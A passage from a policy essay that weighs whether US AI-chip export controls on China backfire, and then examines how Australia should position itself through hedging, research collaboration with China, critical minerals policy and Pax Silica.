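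### Do the controls backfire?

Triolo's larger objection is that the controls gave China a better-organised chip industry. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Huawei invested in chip factories and their suppliers, recruited toolmaking teams and began to coordinate much of the industry. One observer told Triolo that China's planning agency had "basically given Huawei a blank check". American toolmakers complained that the controls were hurting them while greatly boosting Chinese innovation.

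McGuire replies that chipmaking tools are unusually hard to replace. A factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90 nm chips, a technology from 2004, and ASML's chief executive has said China is 10 to 15 years from matching the company's most advanced machines. McGuire attributes much of China's progress to gaps in the controls. China bought 90 of ASML's more advanced DUV machines in 2024, 70% of the worldwide total, and Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service tools that Americans could not.

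But McGuire's figures also partly support Triolo. Chinese toolmakers had only 14% of their home market in 2023, but that was more than double their share in 2020. Expectations of tighter rules probably also encouraged the stockpiling.

Substitution could also speed up as Chinese developers use more Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI, AI companies that cannot get enough Nvidia chips find faults in Huawei's software, and Huawei's fixes make its chips more attractive. Epoch AI considers this feedback loop real but still at an early stage. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese institute, told Science and Technology Daily that Chinese chips can be used for major workloads before they match foreign ones. He said moving inference onto them would free the best chips for developing new models, so even a mediocre Chinese chip could indirectly help with training.

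Defenders of the controls answer that selling China better chips would help it more. According to an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, where McGuire works, three million of Nvidia's H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This fits Epoch AI's figures, since an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100. The article's other claim, that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's, does not fit them. A hundredfold increase on Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for Huawei would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia makes this year.

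McGuire seems to have the better case until about 2030. The controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, and Chinese suppliers are growing too slowly to fill the gap. Triolo's case is stronger after that. Epoch AI expects Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory to grow quickly, and Huawei plans to start stacking layers of circuits in its AI chips in 2030 to get around the limits of its printing tools. Nobody can observe how Huawei would have done if its customers could still buy freely from Nvidia.

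Jiang's description of a "slowly maturing" industry has held up, and so have the Chinese experts' doubts about cost, at least for training. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's B300 gives 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the stronger Ascend 950, assuming the B300 costs $40,000 and the Ascend $20,000. The two chips' memory can supply about the same amount of data per dollar, which often matters more when a model is answering users.

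## What should Australia and other US allies do?

Australia has almost no part in making advanced chips, and it did not write the American rules. Jiang's advice to Canberra is therefore about how closely to follow Washington on trade and technology in general, and she never says whether Australia should support the chip controls. She wants Australia to do more hedging, which means keeping useful ties with two rival powers instead of aligning with one on everything. Pieced together from her 2023 writing, the argument has four steps:

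1. Australia will follow the United States on strategic matters, and Beijing expects it to.
2. Trade, economics and technology need not all count as strategic.
3. Both governments increasingly treat them as if they did, which erodes trade and personal ties.
4. Australia should therefore hedge outside the strategic core.

In her report for China Matters, Jiang notes that the Albanese government repaired relations with Beijing without greatly altering Australia's strategic policy. Few people in Canberra would dispute this, and it is her best evidence that Australia can improve ties with China without weakening its alliance with the United States.

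For the third step, she points to police raids on consulting firms in China and a campaign there that rewards people for reporting suspicious individuals. Chinese investment in Australia fell every year from 2016 to 2021. But she says overall trade between the two countries was largely unaffected, so the damage up to 2023 was mostly to investment and personal contacts.

### A Chinese perception that Jiang wants to change

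The claim in the title of Jiang's article for Pearls and Irritations, that Australia "will always follow the US", is a view she attributes to China and wants Canberra to change. Most of the scholars she interviewed said American pressure explained Australian policy, and some could not believe that Australia had chosen its side independently.

Other scholars had noticed that Australia sometimes acted against China before Washington did. It was the first country to ban Huawei from its 5G network (in 2018, although Jiang's report gives 2017) and the first to call for an independent inquiry into the origin of COVID. They thought Australia feared abandonment by the United States and saw hostility to China as a "shortcut" to keeping the alliance. They considered this fear needless because Washington was looking for allies, and they advised Australia to copy the Southeast Asian countries that get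 what they can from both powers. Jiang replies that they underestimate how worried US allies were during Trump's first term.

If Beijing believes that Australia simply does what Washington wants, it has little reason to deal with Canberra directly and may as well wait until its relations with Washington improve. Jiang therefore suggests that Australia announce cooperation with China, "no matter how small or tokenistic", around the same time as it announces cooperation with the United States. Her example is joint work against scams that target Chinese students in Australia. She also recommends renewable energy and climate technology initiatives that include both China and the United States, a private dialogue between prominent Australians and Chinese, and a government endowment for independent research on China.

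None of this would burden Australia much or give Washington much reason to object. But it might not persuade Beijing that Australia acts independently. Many of the experts Jiang describes attributed even the Huawei ban to American influence, and an anti-scam programme is much weaker evidence of independence.

### Research with China

Jiang's case is strongest on science. In *Undue suspicion of Chinese Australian scientists slows progress* (2023), Jiang rejects two assumptions behind criticism of joint research with China: that whatever helps Chinese technology must harm Australia, and that knowledge flows only from Australia to China. China accounts for about 25% of the world's research spending and Australia for 1%. Up to 15% of engineering and IT academics in Australia were born in China.

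In 2020 the responsible minister vetoed several research grants that experts had recommended, without explaining why. Academics told Jiang that they were now reluctant to apply because of their birthplace or past collaborations. The government never sees the projects these people decide not to propose, so it can easily underestimate how much research its suspicion discourages. Jiang wants clear guidance on which collaborations are unacceptable, and incentives for joint research in areas without security concerns. She also suggests holding conferences in third countries, so that neither government has to screen the other's academics.

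More recent figures support Jiang's view of what Australia stands to lose. Laurenceson and Sun (2026) report that since 2020, 52% of Australia's science, technology, engineering and mathematics papers in the world's most-cited 10% had a Chinese co-author, three times the share with an American co-author. But Cooney O’Donoghue (2024) found that joint projects with China funded by the Australian Research Council, the government's main funder of research outside medicine, had declined substantially since 2019. Scientists seem to have kept publishing together while public money for joint work shrank. Some of those papers will have come from projects that began before the decline, so its full effect on publications may not be visible yet.

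Deciding which areas have no security concerns is harder. Strider Technologies' *From Innovation to Weaponization* (2026) warns that Australia has no formal restrictions on collaboration with research institutions tied to the Chinese army. It cites newspaper reports that Australian academics and scientists from China, including some at the army's Academy of Military Science, wrote papers together on secure communications. Strider sells intelligence on such risks, so it has an interest in stressing them, but the example is serious. Jiang's proposal would presumably exclude this kind of collaboration.

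Many fields are less clear. A better alloy, for example, could go into a car or a missile. A metals researcher told Laurenceson and Sun that Chinese universities could do in one year what might take Australia five. Australian universities also rely partly on American judgments in such cases. According to UTS (2026), they are often advised to check lists of military-linked Chinese universities that the US government produced or funded.

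### Can technology be split?

The step that separates strategic from ordinary technology is the hardest to defend, and much of the case against it comes from Jiang herself. In October 2023 she named technology as a field where Australia need not follow the US. About three weeks later, on a panel recorded in the Australia-China Relations Institute's *The PRC’s foreign policy in the post-COVID era* (2023), she said that governments no longer keep economic and security interests separate, most obviously in technology. In January 2023 she had written that almost all new technologies are dual-use and can be considered strategic. If so, a policy of protecting only strategic technology would still cover almost all new technologies.

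American officials describe their approach as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning tight protection for a few technologies and openness for the rest. Jiang complains that the yard keeps growing and nobody can tell where it ends. Clear guidance would not stop that growth, but it would help a physicist who might otherwise spend months on an application that the minister then vetoes.

Jiang offers a more useful test in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australia Needs to Think Beyond China About Data Security*. She mainly asks how sensitive the information is, and treats the maker's nationality as an additional risk. She supports banning TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from government work devices because it collects sensitive data, but points out that American apps do too. She would allow only apps on an approved list. A Chinese security camera in a museum records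 little that a visitor could not photograph, but an intelligence agency has good reason to avoid the same camera.

This works better for cameras than for chips. The museum's camera stays in the museum, but the owner of an AI chip can switch it from running online shopping to analysing satellite images, or rent it to someone else. Since the Chinese army has bought chips through civilian intermediaries, a government has to rely on things it can observe, such as the chip's performance and the buyer's country. Any rule based on these will also block a lot of ordinary commerce.

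It could still make sense to accept that cost for a few very powerful chips and refuse it for phones, solar panels and most research. Jiang does not say whether the chip controls belong inside the yard. Her writing fits either answer, because the controls first covered a fairly narrow set of products but Washington has repeatedly widened them.

She comes closest to the subject in *Winning hearts and minds*, a late 2022 report on scientific talent. It mentions the October 2022 limits on US citizens and permanent residents working in China's chip industry. It then says that Australia could attract scientists caught between the two powers if it avoids "following the US in imposing similar restrictions". Jiang could be referring to those limits or, just as plausibly, to American investigations of scientists with Chinese links, which take up much of the surrounding discussion.

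### The Australian debate

James Laurenceson took a clearer position less than three weeks after the controls came out. In his article for the University of Technology Sydney, he called them containment and wrote that Australia "need not feel compelled to fall into line". He argued that slower growth in China would slow Australia's growth too, and that supporting unilateral American measures would undercut Canberra's commitment to international rules.

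He also doubted that containment would work. Income per person in China was less than a third of the American level. If domestic reforms raised it to half the American level, China's economy would be about twice the size of America's, because China has about four times as many people. China could then spend more on making its own technology.

This is a good argument against the hope that chip controls will stop China's rise, but it does not address the narrower aim of limiting China's computing power, where the controls have been much more successful. Laurenceson also does not estimate how much of China's growth depends on advanced chips. Australia mainly sells China commodities, so its losses might be small. Laurenceson expected the controls to leak because Washington had failed to organise other chip-producing countries. That argument became somewhat weaker in 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands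 introduced their own controls.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, has published the case for closer alignment on its commentary site, The Strategist. *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* describes economic security as inseparable from national security. Jiang said much the same on the panel, but she regrets that the two have become linked, while the article calls for Australia to build an industrial policy around that link.

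ASPI proposed a government-backed Australian chip industry in 2022. The newer article puts Australia's advantage further down the supply chain, in energy, minerals and land. It recommends concentrating on a few areas, such as mineral processing and power for data centres, and using long-term purchase contracts to protect investors from subsidised competitors. This seems more realistic because Australia already has these resources, while an advanced chip factory would have to start from almost nothing.

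The Strategist's *Critics of US need to explain Australia’s place in a China-dominated region* (2026) challenges opponents of the alliance to describe how Australia would flourish without an American presence. Jiang does not propose leaving the alliance, so this challenge has little bearing on her argument. A more serious problem is that Australia may not get to decide which matters are strategic. She conceded this on the panel, predicting that Washington would press its allies to follow its restrictions and that Canberra would then "have to make a choice, unfortunately".

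### How much choice allies have had

The Netherlands and Japan had more bargaining power than Australia, because their companies make tools that chip factories cannot easily replace. The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure. In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed with Washington to tighten export controls. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands extended its controls to some of ASML's older DUV machines in September.

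Japan and the Netherlands still kept some discretion, and continued to sell and service chipmaking tools in China. When Washington extended its authority over foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted exports from these two countries, which had their own controls. An ally in this position can write its own rules or risk having the American ones apply to its companies. If it writes its own, it can at least decide on timing, licences and repairs.

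The US also depends on its allies. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the controls' effectiveness depends on how supply is structured, and that the necessary technologies are spread across several countries. An ally's influence therefore depends largely on which of these technologies it makes.

Australia has no equivalent of ASML. Even if Canberra rejected the chip controls, an Australian company would still need an American licence to resell restricted Nvidia chips to China. The effect of Australia's position would be mainly diplomatic. A public refusal might weaken Beijing's belief that Australia always follows the United States, and a public endorsement would strengthen it.

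### Australia's course since 2025

Minerals give Australia more influence than chips do. Prime Minister Albanese and President Trump signed a critical minerals framework in October 2025, the same month China announced its widest rare-earth controls. According to *Critical Minerals*, from the Australian Embassy in the United States, each government would provide at least US$1 billion within six months towards projects worth US$8.5 billion, to supply defence and other advanced technologies. *Australia endorses G7 critical minerals declaration* (King 2026) puts Australia's own commitments to the sector since 2022 at A$28 billion, including A$17.5 billion for a production tax incentive and A$1.2 billion for a strategic reserve.

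Jiang might see this as more securitisation, since Canberra now treats part of its mining industry as a matter of defence. But China had already shown that it would restrict mineral exports. Her idea of securitisation covers both well-founded and exaggerated fears, so it does little to help Canberra tell them apart.

In December 2025 Australia also became one of seven founding signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) recognises the importance of cooperating to enforce each country's policies on sensitive technologies. This brings Australia closer to the American approach but does not commit it to the chip controls. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the declaration non-binding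 and finds no new semiconductor policies in it.

Joining Pax Silica is compatible with hedging. The Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* lists India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates among the participants, and none of them sides with Washington on everything. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). This is unlikely to reassure Beijing. When the United States and nine participants signed a further declaration in November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused them of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security.

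Australia has been slower to follow its partners on consumer technology. In *Warning that Australia's rules on cars and cybersecurity lags behind*, Curtis reports an MP's complaint that the country is years behind on the security risks of Chinese-made cars. Laurenceson (2025) argues that Australia has not entirely abandoned hedging, even since AUKUS, its 2021 security partnership with the United States and Britain. Australia may therefore already be doing some of what Jiang recommends, but with little effort to make Beijing aware of it.

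It has also become less clear what following Washington would involve. An ally that had copied the Biden administration's limits on AI chips and kept them would have been stricter than the United States by January 2026, after Washington eased its policy on Nvidia's H200. That is a good reason for Canberra to make its own judgments about technology, as Jiang wants, though they could be stricter than Washington's.
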